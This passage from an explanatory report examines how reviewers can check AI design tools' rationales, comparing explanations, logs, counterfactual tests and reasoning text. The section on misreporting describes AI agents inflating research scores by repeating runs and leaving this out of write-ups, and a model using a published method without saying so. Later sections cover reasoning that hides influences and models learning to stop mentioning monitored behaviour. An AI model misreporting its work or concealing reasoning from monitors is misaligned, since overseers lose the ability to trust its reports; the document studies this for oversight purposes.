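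Explanations helped more clearly in *LLM4Trust* (2026), in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trust evaluation, or judging how far one party can trust another. With a model's explanations, their accuracy rose by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. The study is small, and explanations that lead people to agree with the model will also increase their accuracy whenever the model is usually right.

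Giving people something to check may work better than giving them reasons. In a small study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. The researchers then ran a large controlled experiment. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

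According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer to evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

None of these experiments asked people to review a web page or poster. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) comes closest, since it studies novices who ask a chatbot for charts and must then judge the charts, the chatbot's claims about them, and its attempts to repair them. It notes that remedies such as citing sources and expressing uncertainty generally assume that people can evaluate the evidence. Imteyaz and colleagues compared rationales with interfaces but did not measure how often readers notice a mismatch. Researchers could measure this by giving reviewers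 the same set of pages, some with planted faults, and varying only whether the pages come with no text, the tool's rationale, or a list of things to try.

### Why design is a hard case

A design reviewer can check the page by using it, as anyone can, whereas the people in Palod and colleagues' experiment had no practical way to check an answer.

Many faults in a generated page appear only when someone uses it. A reviewer can see in a screenshot that a header the tool promised to make blue is still white, but has to enter a wrong date to find out that the page gives patients no way to recover from one. Someone who tests the appointment tabs with a mouse will find that they work, and may never discover that patients who can't use a mouse can't operate them.

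Confirming five of a rationale's ten claims from a screenshot can make a reviewer more likely to believe the other five, which the screenshot doesn't show. However, the tools that Imteyaz and colleagues tested matched their rationales least well on briefs about behaviour. Imteyaz and colleagues also note that product managers, engineers and clients without design training increasingly review such pages, and may be the least able to recognise missing functions.

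The professional language of a rationale adds to the difficulty because it reads like design documentation. Imteyaz and colleagues note that it lacks the accountability that makes documentation meaningful. If a human designer writes that the contrast is accessible, a reviewer can ask how they measured it and hold them to the answer, but a tool can produce the same sentence without measuring anything.

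The reviewer also can't tell from a single page whether the tool tailored the layout to the clinic, so they would have to see pages made from other briefs.

The reviewer can still get some use out of the rationale by turning each claim into a test. For example, "Patients can cancel a booking" becomes "make a booking and try to cancel it". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that the value of explanations depends on how much effort they take to check, so a tool that supplied test steps would probably help a reviewer more than one that supplied reasons.

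### How researchers caught agents misreporting their work

An AI agent can also describe its product accurately while misleading readers about the work behind it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clear case from a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better way to train language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement after an adjustment for training time, and Fable's method did not improve performance.

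Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements. Both write-ups described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect. They barely acknowledged the existing work that the methods drew on.

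The researchers discovered this by reviewing the submissions together with the transcripts and the models' reasoning. The transcripts showed that both models had recognised that repeating the runs would falsely inflate their scores. Fable had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Owen and Bye do not determine how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the researchers could exclude the inflated scores without knowing the cause.

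A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably encountered the paper in training. It based its method on part of the published one without mentioning this. The researchers found that it had searched the code for "SDPO", the published method's abbreviation, and a write-up would not normally include such evidence.

Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" and misled mainly by omission, so comparing each statement with the finished product would have missed much of the problem. A design tool could mislead in a similar way by generating 50 nearly identical pages, keeping the one that happened to score best with an automated accessibility checker, and writing that it had "optimised the page for accessibility". The score would be real, but the tool might do much worse on the next clinic's page.

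EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports a larger assessment in December 2026 that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers. It draws a similar lesson about the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

### What each check can establish

Reviewers have several ways to check a tool's work, and each can miss something that another would catch.

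| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing claims against the artefact | Whether the page has the features described and whether they work | Faults the rationale doesn't mention, and the reasons for any choice |
| Logging tool calls and versions | Which files, templates, commands and models the system used, and in what order | Computation inside the models, and any step outside the log |
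| Varying the brief | Which parts of the brief change the pages | Influences that nobody varied, and sometimes the cause of one particular choice |
| Reading the reasoning text | Plans, doubts and admissions that give the reviewer something to investigate | Influences that the text omits |

Testing the page shows that the notice about unpaid bills exists and is easy to read. A log might show that the tool looked up average incomes in the district, which would be suspicious but wouldn't prove that the figures affected the page. If the association between the district's name and unpaid bills is in the model's weights, the log may show nothing unusual. The reviewer can look for the influence directly with a counterfactual test that changes only the district's name.

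A reviewer who suspects that a template was copied may find it quickest to check the log for a record of the tool loading the file. If the model instead reproduced the template from its training, the reviewer can look for the same layout on pages made from very different briefs. A repeated layout would show that the model has a default, but the reviewer would need to find the original template to prove copying.

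Logs are also the best starting point for assigning responsibility. They should record the brief, the versions of the model and templates, the random seed if there is one, and every later edit, including edits by people. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether an earlier test still applies to the current tool. The system should write the log automatically, because a log composed by the model is another report that someone has to check.

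Asking the tool for its reasons afterwards gives a reviewer much weaker evidence than reading its reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. The models processed the added text as if they had written it. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers, but the models systematically failed to acknowledge this influence when the researchers asked about it.

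The order of the checks may matter too. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people should do their own reasoning before they see the AI's, although their experiment didn't test this. A reviewer following this suggestion would use the page and write down any problems before opening the rationale. This takes no extra work and keeps the rationale from influencing the reviewer's first impression.

### Whether imperfect reasoning text still helps

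Reasoning text can be useful to a reviewer even if it often leaves out what influenced the model. An admission in the text can be strong evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

Suppose a tool copies a forbidden template on 100 of every 1,000 pages. When it does, its reasoning mentions the template 40% of the time. On the other 900 pages, its reasoning wrongly suggests copying 1% of the time. These invented rates give the following results:

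| | Reasoning mentions copying | Reasoning doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool copied the template | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Tool did not copy it | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

A page whose reasoning mentions copying has an 82% chance (40/49) of being a copy, compared with 10% for pages in general. The reviewer can find 40 of the 100 copies by investigating those 49 pages. If the reasoning doesn't mention copying, the chance falls only from 10% to 6.3% (60/951), so the reviewer can't treat those pages as safe.

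Reasoning text can also be informative without being a faithful explanation. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) divides reasoning into tenths to study how it develops. Its measurements can inform monitoring "without assuming intermediate tokens are inherently faithful explanations". For instance, if a tool's reasoning repeatedly mentions the same accessibility problem, the reviewer could test that part of the page first, whether or not the reasoning influenced the design.

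However, the reviewer may not have access to the full reasoning. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of it. A summary might omit the one sentence that reveals a problem, such as Fable's remark about fishing for checkpoints.

Tools may also be more likely to omit the influences that matter most for oversight. A tool might mention that it followed the brand guide but leave out that it used a forbidden template. An average disclosure rate measured on harmless influences would then overstate how useful the rationales are for oversight. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* also cites earlier work in which models produced innocent-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful actions.

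Using the reasoning text for oversight can also make it less informative. Suppose the group rejects every page whose reasoning mentions the template, and the tool's developer trains the model to win approval. The model could learn to stop copying, or just to stop mentioning the template. If it keeps copying at the same rate but mentions the template in only 5 of the 100 cases, the reviewer will find 5 copies instead of 40. Pages whose reasoning doesn't mention the template will have a 9.6% chance of being copies (95/986), almost the same as pages in general. To avoid encouraging such omissions, the reviewer should use the reasoning text to decide what to investigate, and reject a page only for faults that the page, the log or a test confirms.
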